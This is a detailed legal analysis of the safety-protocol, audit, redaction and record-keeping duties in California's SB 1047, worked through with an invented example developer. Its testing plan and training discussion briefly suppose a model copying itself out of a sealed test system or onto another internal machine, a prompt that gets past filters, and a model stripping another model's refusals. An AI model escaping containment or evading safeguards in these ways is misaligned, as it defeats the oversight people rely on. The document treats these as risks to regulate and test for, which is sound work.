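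Item (B) made up for some of the loss by calling for checkable requirements. A commitment such as "We will pause if the results are concerning" would probably have failed that test. But a company could have satisfied item (B) by requiring its safety committee to meet, discuss the results and sign a decision. An outsider could then check that the meeting took place without learning in advance what result would have stopped the release.

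Section 22603(b)(2) covered tests "used in the assessment", so a company that ran 12 tests and relied on 8 could have argued that it had to keep records of only those 8. The section required companies to keep the records but not to publish them. thezvi writes that "we also get to examine and replicate the safety test results", which goes further than the section, since a university researcher could not have demanded the records, though an auditor could have.

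### The dispute over naming tests in advance

The change answered a complaint from Anthropic, one of the companies that the bill would have regulated. In a letter of 23 July to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) objected that a training run may last several months, and that it was impractical to set out all the pre-release tests comprehensively and reproducibly before starting one. The company described safety protocols as "wet clay" and warned that prescriptive rules might lock the industry into poor practices. It said that its leaders, including the chief executive, had spent months drafting its Responsible Scaling Policy, but that it still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch.

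Calvin, writing for one of the bill's sponsors, similarly explained the amendment by saying that testing can be iterative and that it might not be possible to specify the tests at the start. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. They did so only in part, because Anthropic had also wanted the state to let companies decide entirely for themselves what the protocol contained.

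If a company cannot describe a test in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it, there is reason to doubt that its own staff can run it reliably. Two employees might give the model different tools or count different answers as successes. If the results then changed between March and September, the company would not know whether the model or the test had changed. It is also unclear why precision would lock anyone into a bad test, since other researchers can find a test's faults more easily if they know exactly how it works.

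This reply doesn't answer the complaint about naming *all* the tests in advance. In February the example developer can describe its volunteer study in full detail, but it can't describe a test for an unexpected ability that appears in August. A company that had to list every test might also have listed only safe and familiar ones, to be sure it could follow its protocol as written.

But the July text also required a procedure for modifying the protocol, so the company could have added a test in August or replaced one that had turned out to be useless. It would have had to do some paperwork and leave a visible record that the plan had changed. That would have been a small burden for a company improving its tests, and the record would have made it harder for a company to quietly drop a test its model had failed. Anthropic was right that a complete list was unrealistic. A better amendment would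 have kept the duty to name some tests and results in advance, and let the developer add others as it learned more.

Anthropic also pointed out that the text might have created a catch-22 by preventing outsiders from testing a model until the developer had tested it. The enrolled bill largely avoids this, because the duties before release do not apply to using a model only for training or "reasonable evaluation".

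### How long a test stays useful

The case for flexibility is stronger if tests go out of date during a training run. Suppose the example developer has 30 hacking tasks for testing its models in February 2025. Its previous model solved 6, and the company decides that a score of 20 will call for stronger safeguards. In September the new model solves all 30. The company now knows it needs stronger safeguards, but the test can't show how far the model is beyond the danger line. The company needs harder tasks to decide how strong the safeguards should be, and it could not have known in February how hard those tasks should be.

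A reassuring test result can also become outdated without any change to the model's weights, because users find better prompts and programmers write better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. The safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues allows for this with a buffer that assumes a year of expected improvement from prompting and scaffolding, as well as additional training with more than 10% of the computing power of the original run. Once the model exceeds this buffer, the developer must prepare a new safety case.

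For the example developer, a buffer of one year from release would end on 1 November 2026, halfway through the model's time on the market. A 10% training buffer would cover about 10^25 operations, while the bill made the company responsible for derivatives fine-tuned with up to three times as many. With these buffers, the plan would need a new test after a year, or sooner if the company learned that someone had fine-tuned the model heavily. The bill already required a yearly re-evaluation of safeguards and procedures, but a fixed yearly date does not adjust for how fast the methods around a model improve.

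Buhl and colleagues share some of Anthropic's doubts about detailed commitments. They think highly specific ones may be inappropriate for more capable future systems, which people understand poorly and whose safeguards are changing quickly. But they want developers who are given more flexibility to justify their choices, including why a model below a given capability threshold is safe enough. The enrolled bill relaxed the commitments without requiring the protocol to include such a justification.

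### A plan for the example developer

The example developer could have settled the plan below in February and left the exact tasks for the records. The plan names the abilities that matter, a test for each, the result that triggers action, and the changes that require a retest. The numbers are invented, and a real company would need specialists to set its own.

| Capability | Test | Trigger | Action | Retest after modification |
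|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping a novice make a biological weapon | 40 volunteers attempt a harmless substitute task, 20 of them with the bare model | At least 4 more people finish with the model than without it | Keep the weights private; sell access only if skilled testers fail to get round the filter in a week | After fine-tuning on biology data or any change to the filter |
| Attacking critical infrastructure | The bare model makes 10 attempts to take over an isolated copy of a company network | Any attempt succeeds | Tighten access to the weights; offer hacking-related functions only to customers the company has checked | Before connecting the model to new software tools |
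| Acting without oversight | The model makes 20 attempts to copy itself out of a sealed test system | Any attempt succeeds | Pause training and internal use until engineers have fixed the weakness | Before giving the model new permissions |
| Modifying or creating models | The model has 48 hours to remove a weaker model's refusals | It does as well as a skilled engineer | Bar the model from training systems; repeat the other tests on copies that it has modified | After fine-tuning that improves its programming |

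The company would run the automated tests every month during training and all four tests before release. The monthly interval is also invented, and companies set their own intervals in their voluntary policies. The volunteer study is too slow to repeat every month, so the company could use written biology questions between studies and run the next study earlier than planned if the scores rose sharply.

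The first trigger is deliberately low. If 6 people finished with the model and 2 without it, the company would have to act, even though chance could easily explain the difference. If all 8 would have finished anyway, random assignment would put at least 6 in the model's group about 12% of the time. The trigger is low because after a false alarm the company would lose some sales and have to strengthen its filter, but if it waited for near certainty, it might release a model that helps people make weapons.

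The plan would also need a rule for tests that have become too easy for the model. For example, the protocol might require that when the model succeeds in more than 80% of its attempts at a test, the company write a harder version within 30 days and treat the trigger as met in the meantime. The company could then improve its tests, but it could not use the lack of a good test as a reason to carry on.

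Whether a developer had to retest a modified model would have depended heavily on its protocol. Section 22603(b)(1) required an assessment of the covered model without mentioning derivatives, whereas items (C) and (D) plainly extended the testing procedure to them. Suppose that in March 2026 the example developer lets its model run programs on customers' computers. The weights are the same, but access to tools is a post-training modification, so the plan requires the company to repeat the network test before turning the feature on. Turning it on first would break the protocol, even if the model then failed all 10 attempts.

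## Carrying out the protocol and reviewing it each year

The example developer had to put its protocol, including the testing plan, into force before training began. From then on, it had to follow the protocol, keep it up to date, and hire an outsider to check its compliance.

### Why the duties began before training

In the text the California Legislature passed, section 22603(a) lists what a developer must do "before beginning to initially train a covered model". The protocol is needed this early because a model can be dangerous while it is still in training, before the public uses it. Suppose that by July 2025 the example developer's half-trained model can already give useful help with pathogens. A thief who copies the weights that month has a dangerous model, even if the company planned to add a filter in October. The model could also do damage inside the company. Engineers might connect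 it to the internal network to test how well it programs, and it might use that access to copy itself to another machine.

The bill's rules on release would not have covered either case, because they did not apply to training or reasonable evaluation. From March to October, the company would have worked mainly under the duties in section 22603(a). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill similarly in June, saying that developers would create governance programmes before training and assess the risks afterwards.

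The bill does not define "initially", but the word probably separates a model's first training from later adjustments. Fine-tuning above the bill's threshold also counts as initial training, so a firm planning such fine-tuning would have needed its protocol before starting.

The trigger for writing a protocol works badly when a training run grows. Suppose a company plans a run of 8 x 10^25 operations at a cost of $120 million. The planned model falls below the computing threshold, so the company writes no protocol. When the results are promising, it extends the run to 1.1 x 10^26 operations. It has then trained a covered model, but the deadline for the protocol passed months ago. The bill has no rule for this case. A careful company would have written the protocol before extending the run, and a court might have accepted that as the best it could do.

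### Continuing duties in a list of preparations

A developer could not finish everything on the list before training. It had to review the protocol every year to account for changes in the capabilities of the model, which does not exist before training. It also had to follow the protocol as written and publish later amendments, which would take years.

Summaries of the bill reflect this oddity. The law firm Pillsbury (2024) lists the annual review twice, under requirements before training and under certification and reporting. The campaign's *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* places everything on the list "prior to and during training", which still leaves out the years after release.

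The cause was probably an amendment in June. The spring draft, as reproduced by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, imposed the duties before training "and until that covered model is the subject of a limited duty exemption", which was for models without hazardous capabilities. A model that never qualified would have stayed under the duties indefinitely. When the committee abolished the exemption, it also removed the "until" clause, and nobody replaced it.

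Courts would probably have rejected an argument that a company only had to arrange for a yearly review before training, and not hold one. A review of how a model's capabilities have changed can only happen once the model exists, and the act required courts to interpret it liberally.

### Following the protocol as written

Section 22603(a)(4) required the developer to "ensure" that the protocol was implemented "as written". This was stricter than the duty to take reasonable care, which the bill applied to safeguards and to tracing a model's actions. For example, if the protocol called for monthly automated tests and one was missed because the contractor who ran them was ill, the company would have broken its protocol even if it had chosen and supervised the contractor with reasonable care. It would not have owed a civil penalty for this alone, since penalties depended on harm or an imminent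 threat to public safety.

The duty to follow the protocol applied even when departing from it would have improved safety. If an engineer replaced a hacking test with a better one, the company would have broken the protocol unless its text allowed the substitution. A sensible protocol would have let a named person substitute a harder test if they recorded the reason and the date.

To carry out this duty, the developer had to designate senior personnel to be responsible for compliance by employees and contractors. The provision ends with the words "monitoring and reporting on implementation", which do not quite fit the grammar of the sentence. In the June draft, the senior personnel's three jobs were ensuring compliance, monitoring and reporting on implementation, and conducting audits. The final bill moved audits to a separate subdivision, but it is still reasonable to read monitoring and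 reporting as work for the senior personnel.

The bill does not specify who should receive their reports, which might have gone to the board or only to a chief executive who wanted the model finished. If employees complained internally, the whistleblower provisions would have given directors another source of information, because the company would have had to share the complaints and its responses every quarter with officers and directors whom the complaints did not implicate.

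The bill also does not define "senior" or require the person to be independent of the team building the model. The example developer could have appointed its head of research, who would then have been responsible both for finishing the model by October and for ensuring that work stopped after a bad test result. It would have done better to appoint someone who could pause training without the head of research's permission. The audit would have created some pressure to do this, since the auditor had to assess the senior personnel's "empowerment" as well as their designation.

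An AI company may hire contractors to attack its filters, guard its buildings or write training examples. The example developer would have needed to put the relevant rules in their contracts and check that the contractors followed them. A customer's engineers are neither employees nor contractors of the developer, so this supervisory duty would not have covered them.

### The yearly review and the yearly re-evaluation

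The bill gave the developer two similar yearly duties. Under section 22603(a)(6), it had to review the protocol to account for changes in the model's capabilities and in industry best practices, and modify it "if necessary". Under section 22603(d), it had to re-evaluate the "procedures, policies, protections, capabilities, and safeguards" that it had implemented under the section. "Capabilities" here probably means the capability to carry out a full shutdown, since the section tells developers to implement that one. The example developer might therefore have rehearsed a shutdown every year.

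A company could have done the review and the re-evaluation together, but they could have led to different work. Suppose somebody publishes a prompt in August 2026 that gets past the filters on most companies' models. The example developer's model is no more capable than before, and the industry has not yet settled on a response, so the review might not have had to address the prompt. The re-evaluation would have had to address it, because the filter is one of the safeguards. Or suppose competitors start testing whether their models can help someone build a radiological weapon. The review would have had to consider adding such a test, even if all the existing safeguards worked perfectly.

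The final text states no purpose for the re-evaluation and attaches no consequence to it. Earlier wording in the committee's analysis called for re-evaluation "in light of the growing capabilities of covered models" and as reasonably necessary to stop the model or its users from removing or bypassing the safeguards. Under that wording, the company would have known what to look for. The final text does not require the company to repair a safeguard that turns out to be useless, although the general duties of care and the ban on unreasonable risk usually would have.

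The annual review required the developer to make any necessary modifications to the protocol, but the bill did not specify what they had to be necessary for. The best answer comes from item (A), which required the protocol to specify protections that would amount to reasonable care. If the model had become better at biology, or other companies had found a cheap and effective safeguard, the old protections might no longer have been enough, and a change would have been necessary. The developer would have made this judgement first. It could have decided every year that nothing needed changing, and the bill did not require it to write down why.

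A review could also have loosened the protocol. If competitors stopped running a slow and expensive test, the example developer could have cited industry practice as a reason to stop too. Only the standard of reasonable care would have limited this, and only weakly if every company relaxed its practices at the same time.

A year is also a long time between reviews in this field. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote that serious misuse might be possible in as little as one to three years, and that methods for reducing the risks were changing rapidly. Section 22603(a)(6) did not require an earlier review if the model suddenly improved, but the protocol could have required one, for example within two weeks of any test result that reached a trigger.

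### The independent audit

From 1 January 2026, a developer of a covered model had to retain a third-party auditor every year to check its compliance with all of section 22603. The auditor would have had access to unredacted materials as necessary, and the report had to contain:

- a detailed assessment of the steps the developer had taken to comply;
- any instances of noncompliance that the auditor found, and any recommendations for improvement;
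- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including the senior personnel;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The June draft would have given auditors more power, but only from 2028. A developer would then have needed a certificate of compliance from an auditor accredited by the Frontier Model Division, the proposed regulator, before using or releasing a covered model. Another version from before the August amendments, summarised on Plural Policy's *Scott Wiener* page, also started yearly audits in 2028. The enrolled bill moved the audits up to 2026 but did not require auditors to be accredited or developers to get a certificate before release. The example developer could therefore have sold its model for months before an auditor reviewed anything, and a bad report would not automatically have taken the model off the market.

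The early start would have caused difficulties because the Government Operations Agency had until 1 January 2027 to issue binding rules for audits. Auditors in 2026 would have had only the bill's reference to "best practices for auditors", and few such practices existed for frontier AI. In 2025, when the same Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed the successor bill, SB 53, it still described AI auditing as a "nascent industry" that needed time to grow. Until the agency issued its rules, there would also have been no detailed test of an auditor's independence. The example developer would have chosen and paid its own auditor, perhaps a firm that hoped to sell it other services.

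The audit provisions contain another drafting slip. Section 22603(e)(2) requires auditors to follow the agency's regulations under subdivision (d) of the relevant Government Code section, but that subdivision covers computing thresholds, and the audit rules are in subdivision (e). An auditor could hardly have used this error to avoid the audit rules, because subdivision (e) states that they are binding and expressly applies them to these audits.

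Auditors would have had to compare the company's conduct with its protocol, which is fairly mechanical if the protocol has checkable rules. Because the audit would have covered compliance with section 22603, which also required reasonable care, they would have had to judge whether the company's precautions were good enough too. An auditor can count the people with access to the weights in an afternoon, but deciding whether 40 volunteers are enough for a biology test takes expertise that few audit firms would have had.

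### Whether audits could bring back prescriptive rules

This second job worried Anthropic. In July, it had asked for a law that would mostly punish companies after a catastrophe. Under that law, before any harm occurred, the state would only make sure that companies had a protocol, followed it and were honest about it, unless a catastrophic risk was imminent. In its letter to Newsom, Anthropic noted that some of the Frontier Model Division's powers had moved to the Government Operations Agency. The agency would have written guidance for developers and rules for the auditors, who would have measured compliance with every requirement, including reasonable care.

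Suppose the agency's guidance recommends testing a model for biological risks every month, and the example developer tests every two months. The guidance does not bind the company. But an auditor who must judge whether the testing is careful enough may use the monthly interval as the standard if there is no better one. The auditor would then report noncompliance, and the company must publish the report with redactions and send it to the Attorney General. After one or two such reports, most companies would probably test monthly even if they didn't think it was useful.

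Several features of the text limit this danger. The agency's binding rules had to serve the integrity, independence, efficiency and effectiveness of the auditing process, so a rule on how often developers must test would have exceeded its authority. The rules also had to be consistent with federal guidance, and the Board of Frontier Models had to approve them. Anthropic pointed out that developers would not have had to adopt an auditor's recommendations. It did not expect the arrangement to cause unnecessary enforcement before harm occurred, though it thought the wording was ambiguous enough to raise concern. It concluded that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs.

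The concern is reasonable, but it is a better argument for careful audit rules than for having no audits. In the same letter, Anthropic listed third-party auditors among the ways to make regulation adaptable. Waiting for harm also has a serious weakness, which a commenter raised on *Re*, a post about Anthropic's July proposals on the forum LessWrong. If a developer worth $5 billion contributes to a catastrophe that costs $400 billion, it can pay for only a small part of the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. An audit can find a missing safeguard before it leads to harm.

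### The officer's signed statement

The developer also had to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The first statement was due within 30 days after the developer first released the model or first used it for anything beyond training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance. If the example developer's engineers had started using the model for ordinary programming on 1 September 2025, the statement would have been due on 1 October, a month before the public release.

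The statement had to include an assessment of the critical harms that the model or its derivatives might reasonably cause or enable, along with the outcome of the pre-release assessment. It also had to describe how the officer verified compliance, including the materials the officer read, any supporting tests, and contact details for outsiders who helped.

The statement also had to assess the risk that following the protocol might not be enough, so the officer could not simply report that everyone had followed it. An honest officer at the example developer might report that the filter stops almost all requests for help with biological weapons, but would offer no protection if a foreign intelligence service stole the weights, which the company's security might not prevent.

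The bill did not require the officer to estimate a probability, and it gave the officer a reason to be vague, because admitting a serious danger could have created evidence that the company was selling a model with an unreasonable risk. The June version of the bill would have required the officer to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Anthropic asked the Legislature to remove references to perjury, and the final bill did not contain them. This change might have led officers to write more candidly, since they would have had less to fear from an honest mistake, but it would also have weakened the deterrent against misleading the state.

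### A calendar for the example developer

The calendar below is for a company that uses the model only for training and evaluation before release. Where the bill doesn't specify a date, the calendar gives a sensible one.

| Date | What happens | Does the bill fix the date? |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2025 | The protocol is in force and the senior personnel are in place | Yes, because training begins the next day |
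| 1 December 2025 | Last day for the first statement of compliance | Yes, 30 days after release |
| 15 January 2026 | The company hires its first auditor | Only in part: audits are yearly from 1 January 2026, but the report has no deadline |
| 28 February 2026 | The company completes its first review and first re-evaluation | No |
| 15 June 2026 | The company amends the protocol to replace a hacking test that has become too easy | No, the company chooses when to amend |
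| 15 July 2026 | Last day to publish the amended protocol | Yes, 30 days after a material modification |
| 1 December 2026 | The company submits its second statement | Only in part: the statement is yearly, but the bill does not set the day |
| 1 January 2027 | Deadline for the agency's first audit rules and guidance | Yes |
| 1 November 2027 | The company withdraws the model | No, the company chooses when to withdraw |

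The date of the first review depends on what "annual" means. The table counts 12 months from the adoption of the protocol. If the bill meant once in every calendar year, the company would have had to finish a review by 31 December 2025, two months after release. The June 2026 amendment would not have replaced the next review, because it changed only one test and a review must reconsider the whole document.

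Inside Global Tech reads the bill as requiring a statement within 30 days of release and another "annually thereafter", which puts the second in December. The officer would have signed the first statement before any audit, but could have used the auditor's findings for the second.

The company would not have owed a third statement on 1 December 2027, because the model would have been off the market for a month. The duty applied only while the model, or a derivative that the company controlled, remained in commercial or public use or available for such use. No officer would therefore have had to attest to the company's compliance during the last 11 months of sales.

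The audits, the review and the re-evaluation had no such end date. A company became a developer by training a covered model, and the bill gave no way for it to stop being one. Under a literal reading of the bill, the example developer would have needed yearly audits even after deleting every copy of the weights. A court would probably have rejected that result. But if the company had kept the weights on a server, someone could still have stolen them, so there would have been good reason to continue the checks.

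## Publication, redaction, records and the Attorney General's access

A developer's staff and auditors would have worked from the full protocol, while the public would have seen a redacted copy. Section 22603(a)(7) of the bill the California Legislature passed would have required the developer to publish the redacted copy "conspicuously" and send it to the Attorney General, who could then have asked to see the full text.

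### Two versions of one document

Developers had to publish a redacted protocol before training, so the example developer had to post its copy by 28 February 2025, eight months before it released the model. thezvi considers transparency the main thing the bill would have added to existing law, partly because the public would have known when companies were training such models. This is roughly right, but the February posting would have shown only that a training run might start soon. A company that reused an old protocol for its next model might have given the public no new information.

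The bill does not define "conspicuously". A link from the company's main safety page would surely have been enough, but not a file that readers could find only by searching for its exact title.

The Attorney General did not need to suspect a violation or get a court order before asking for the full text. But the bill sets no deadline for the company's answer, and it requires the company to "grant access", which may not mean handing over a copy, so a reluctant company might have offered a supervised reading room instead. The larger weakness is that the Attorney General would have started with the same redacted copy as everyone else, and someone in the office would have had to read it and wonder about a gap before asking for the full text.

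### The three grounds for redaction

A company could redact a passage only if doing so was "reasonably necessary" to protect public safety, trade secrets, or information confidential under state and federal law.

The company could redact only what was necessary, so if blacking out one sentence would protect a trade secret, it had to publish the rest of the paragraph. The word "reasonably" gave the company some room for judgement, but a remote possibility of harm would probably not have justified a redaction.

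Public safety is the broadest ground for redaction, because almost any fact about a company's security could help a thief in some scenario. Security engineers have long replied that a good lock should hold even if the burglar knows how it works, as long as he doesn't have the key. On this view, the example developer could have published the rule that two people must approve each copy of the weights and redacted the names of those people.

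The ground for redacting legally confidential information would have mattered less often. Federal law restricts much information about the design of nuclear weapons, for example, so a company might have been unable to publish parts of a test on that subject. A confidentiality agreement with a supplier should not have been enough by itself, because a company could then have hidden any passage by signing a contract about it.

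The bill uses the definition of a trade secret in section 3426.1 of California's Civil Code. The information must have actual or potential economic value because it is not generally known to the public or to others who could profit from it, and its owner must make reasonable efforts to keep it secret. The definition covers methods and processes as well as formulas and programs, so a way of testing models could qualify. A safeguard could not qualify if the company had already described it in a public safety policy or if everyone in the industry knew about it.

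### Three passages from the example developer's protocol

The first passage is the rule that lets only 25 named employees copy the full weights and gives a security engineer 24 hours to check each copy in the log. This is hardly a trade secret, since limiting access and checking logs are ordinary practice. The company could more reasonably redact the 24-hour figure on public safety grounds, since a thief could use it to work out how long he might have to get away. It could also redact any list of the employees' names, because a thief might bribe or threaten them. The number 25 should stay, because it gives a thief little help and shows the public whether a few dozen people or a few thousand can copy the weights. The published rule might then end with "a security engineer checks each entry within REDACTED".

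The second passage sets the threshold for the volunteer study: at least 4 more people finish the substitute task with the model than without it. The task may be a trade secret if specialists spent months designing it and competitors would like to have it. Publishing it could also show a would-be poisoner which skills to practise, and later models might learn the answers from the web. None of these concerns applies to the number 4, which has no obvious market value and helps nobody make a weapon. The threshold records what the company will tolerate, so publishing it would not reveal how capable the company expects its model to be. The company should therefore have published the threshold and redacted the task.

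The third passage provides for a full shutdown if blocking the account of someone preparing a mass-casualty attack has not worked. No competitor would pay to know this. An attacker who read it might spread his work over many accounts, but he could easily have guessed that a company would block accounts first. The passage should stay in the public copy. The company would have a much better case for redacting how it detects such an attack and the list of hospitals and other customers it would disconnect last. A customer list can be a trade secret, and a saboteur could also use this one to see whom a false alarm would hurt.

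These examples show a tension with item (B), which required rules specific enough for an outsider to check. Exact figures make a rule checkable, but they are also what a thief or competitor can most easily use. A company that redacted aggressively could have published the topics its protocol covered without the figures, leaving the public with little more than a promise of strong security.

### Who could object to a redaction

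The Attorney General could have sued over an unnecessary redaction, which would have violated section 22603. A judge could have declared the redaction unlawful and ordered the company to publish the passage. But the Attorney General would first have had to request the full text to judge whether the redaction was necessary.

Auditors, who had access to the full text, might have noticed a problem sooner. Calvin expected audits to help ensure that companies used redactions appropriately. The example developer's first audit would have come almost a year after publication. The developer would also have prepared the public version of the audit report, with redactions on the same three grounds. It could not properly have redacted a finding that it had hidden too much, though it might have redacted the details that made the finding persuasive.

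An employee who knew that a redaction hid only something embarrassing could have told the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, and the bill would have protected the employee from retaliation. Either official could then have published the complaint or a summary of it if this served the public interest, but would first have had to remove confidential information and anything likely to pose an unreasonable risk to public safety.

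The bill gave journalists, researchers and customers no right to challenge a redaction in court. They could have written to the Attorney General, but the bill did not require an answer.

They would also have had little to put in the letter, because the bill did not require the company to publish a reason for each redaction, or even name the ground for it. A reader who found a redaction in the section on shutdowns could not have told whether it covered a telephone number or the shutdown condition itself. A label such as "public safety: staff names" would have told the reader what kind of information was missing without revealing anything useful to an attacker. SB 53 later required companies to describe and justify their redactions where they safely could. The omission from SB 1047 is hard to defend, because a company already needed a lawful reason for each redaction and could have written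 it down with little effort.

### The exemption from the Public Records Act

The California Public Records Act lets anyone request records from a state or local agency and go to court if the agency refuses. The bill exempted from the Act any protocol that a company disclosed to the Attorney General. The redacted copy would have been public anyway, so the exemption's effect would have been to shield the redacted passages from records requests.

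Suppose that in 2026 a journalist suspects the example developer of hiding a weak shutdown rule. She can't use the records act against the company, because the act applies only to public agencies. Without the exemption, she could ask the Attorney General's office for the full protocol, if it had a copy, and sue if it refused. A judge would probably still protect real trade secrets and dangerous details under the act's other exemptions, but might release a passage that the company had no good reason to hide. The exemption removed the most promising way for an outsider to get a court to examine a redaction.

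California's constitution requires the Legislature to justify a law that limits public access to official records. The bill's justification was that full protocols and audit reports might contain companies' proprietary information, or information about models that could threaten public safety if it became public. That is a good reason to withhold some passages, but a weaker one to exempt the whole document, including passages that meet none of the grounds for redaction.

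The exemption covered only protocols and audit reports. The bill has no similar exemption for the yearly statements of compliance or the reports of safety incidents, which companies would also have had to send to the Attorney General. The journalist could therefore have requested the example developer's first statement, including its assessment of the protocol's weaknesses. The Attorney General might have refused, but only on a more general ground that applied to the statement. A cautious company would have kept its secrets out of the statement and might also have been less candid about the protocol's weaknesses.

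### The earlier duty to file with the state

The bill's requirements were quite different in June 2024. The draft in the analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection required developers to give a copy of the protocol to the Frontier Model Division, the proposed regulator, and did not provide for redactions. Section 22603 of that draft did not require developers to publish or retain the protocol. The division would have published anonymised reports of safety incidents.

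In its July letter, Anthropic asked that developers publish a suitably redacted protocol and keep a copy for five years, instead of filing documents with the division. The August amendments adopted this approach, with a longer retention period and access for the Attorney General.

| | June 2024 draft | Enrolled bill |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | Goes to the Frontier Model Division | Stays with the developer; the Attorney General has access on request |
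| Public copy | None | Redacted copy, which also goes to the Attorney General |
| Changes that require an update | Any modification | Material modifications |
| Deadline for an update | 10 business days | 30 days |
| Retention | No duty in section 22603 | While the model is available, plus five years |

The example developer replaced its hacking test on 15 June 2026. Under the June 2024 draft, it would have had to give the division the full new text by about the end of that month, two weeks before the enrolled bill's deadline for the redacted version.

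The bill does not define a material modification, though replacing a test surely is one and correcting a telephone number is not. A company might change a passage that is hidden in the public copy, for example by giving its engineer a week instead of 24 hours to check the log. If the change is material, the company must publish an updated copy even though the visible text is the same. A reader who noticed the update would at least learn that something had changed, and the Attorney General could ask the company what the change was.

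Developers would have had 30 days after a modification to publish the amended protocol, so the public could have learned of a change too late to object. If the example developer had dropped a safeguard on 3 October 2025, it could have released the model on 1 November and published the amended protocol on 2 November. The bill also did not require developers to leave earlier versions online, so outsiders would have needed their own copies to see what had changed.

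The final arrangement gave the public much more than the June draft did, but it weakened official oversight. Under the June draft, a specialist regulator would have received every full protocol automatically and could have compared them. Under the enrolled bill, years might have passed without any state official reading one. But the regulator would also have held every frontier developer's security plans in one place, giving foreign intelligence services good reason to break in. The state could have reduced that danger by having specialists inspect the full texts on the companies' premises, but the bill did not require this.

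### How long the developer kept the full text

A developer had to keep the unredacted protocol for as long as the model was available for "commercial, public, or foreseeably public use", plus five years. It also had to keep records and dates of any updates or revisions, including minor ones that it did not have to publish. The example developer withdraws its model on 1 November 2027, so it would have had to keep the protocol until 1 November 2032, when the first version would have been more than seven and a half years old.

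Old versions of the protocol could have been important in an investigation. Suppose that in 2030 investigators conclude that a thief copied a model's weights in May 2026, and that the company tightened its access rules the following month. The final protocol would make the company look careful, but the dated revisions would show which rules applied on the day of the theft.

The same period applied to audit reports and to the detailed records of tests before release. The company had to keep each internal whistleblower complaint for seven years from its date. If an employee had complained in October 2027 that the company was breaking its protocol, the company would have had to keep the complaint until October 2034, almost two years after it could have destroyed the protocol.

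The retention period might never have ended for a company that published its model's weights, because anyone can keep offering copies and the bill does not make clear whether a model stays "available" after its developer stops distributing it. Keeping the protocol indefinitely would have been the safe course, and it would have cost almost nothing.

A model that a company used only internally is a harder case. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted that the July draft did not mention private use, which left its effect on companies with in-house models unclear. The enrolled bill partly fixed this because its rules on release also covered most internal use, but its retention rule still depended on the model being "made available" for commercial or public use.

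Suppose a company spends $200 million on compute for a covered model, uses it for 18 months to help design the next one, and then deletes it. The company could argue that the retention period never began because it never made the model available to anyone else. The Attorney General could reply that a business's own use is commercial use. But the rule on yearly statements lists models "in" commercial use separately from models "available for" it, which suggests that making a model available means offering it to others. This wording favors the company, although a court would have had to interpret the act liberally.

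The gap did not affect publication, because a company had to publish a redacted protocol before training any covered model, whatever it planned to do with the model. The Attorney General's right to see the full text also applied regardless of the planned use, and a company that had destroyed the document would have been in an awkward position if asked for it. The gap would have mattered most for old versions and test records after the company had finished with the model, when a thief might still have a copy and investigators would want to know how the company had protected it. The drafters could have closed the gap by counting the five years from the last use of any kind. SB 53 also treats internal use separately. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments to that bill replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internal models with confidential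 summaries for the state.

### The former employees' case for publication

A week after Wiener announced the August amendments, two former OpenAI employees wrote to Newsom and the Legislature's leaders in support of the bill. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024), they said they had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop its systems safely, honestly and responsibly. They argued that the public needed accurate information, "not just voluntary disclosures from companies", to take part in decisions about high-risk AI.

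They cited OpenAI's conduct as evidence, alleging that the company had released GPT-4 in India too early, in violation of its own safety procedures, and had claimed to have strict internal security despite a major breach. They also wrote that OpenAI had demanded they give up the right ever to criticise it or risk losing millions of dollars in equity. In their view, the bill required little beyond what AI companies had already promised the White House and the governments at the 2024 Seoul summit. The main difference was that companies would have had to show the public that they were keeping those promises.

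Publishing a protocol would not by itself have shown whether the developer followed it. If OpenAI had published its release procedures before the launch in India, outsiders would have known the rule but would still have needed an auditor or an employee to tell them that the company had broken it. Publication would have made such reports easier to understand, because an employee could have pointed to a rule that everyone could read. However, the bill's new protections covered employees who went to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, but not those who went to a newspaper.

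Saunders and Kokotajlo presented this limit, together with redaction, as a careful balance that protected companies' intellectual property. Anthropic had been more worried about leaks by employees than about publication. It agreed that the public deserved honesty about how safety plans worked, but feared that the July draft's broad whistleblower provisions would encourage spurious complaints that leaked intellectual property. The enrolled bill kept the provisions broad, even covering dangerous models outside its thresholds, but a complaint to a state official is much less likely to reach a competitor than one to the press.

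Redaction also answers most of the security objection to publishing protocols, since companies can most easily justify removing the details that would be most useful to a thief. But companies could also redact too much. The two former employees had argued that OpenAI could not be trusted to describe its own safety practices, yet under the bill OpenAI would have decided first which parts of its protocol the public could read.

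## What legal weight the protocol would have carried

Section 22606 of the bill, as the California Legislature passed it, would have let the Attorney General sue a developer for any violation of the new law, including writing a poor protocol, failing to follow a good one or hiding too much of it. The remedies available would have depended heavily on whether the violation had already hurt anyone.

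### Penalties after harm, court orders before it

The Attorney General could have sought a civil penalty (a fine in a civil case) only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, harm to property or theft, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. No such condition applied to an injunction, which is a court order to do or stop doing something. If the example developer's protocol had left out the conditions for a full shutdown, the Attorney General could have asked a judge in March 2025 to order the company to add them. The company would have owed no penalty for the omission, but it would have risked punishment for contempt if it disobeyed the order.

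thezvi describes the penalties as applying when a violation leads to a critical harm. The text is broader, because it sets no minimum for the injury or damage. If the example developer broke its protocol and its model wrecked $20,000 worth of machinery at a customer's factory as a result, that would have been enough. Theft counts too, and the clause doesn't specify whose property the thief must take. A company that ignored its own access rules and lost its weights to a thief might therefore have owed a penalty for a theft of which it was itself the victim.

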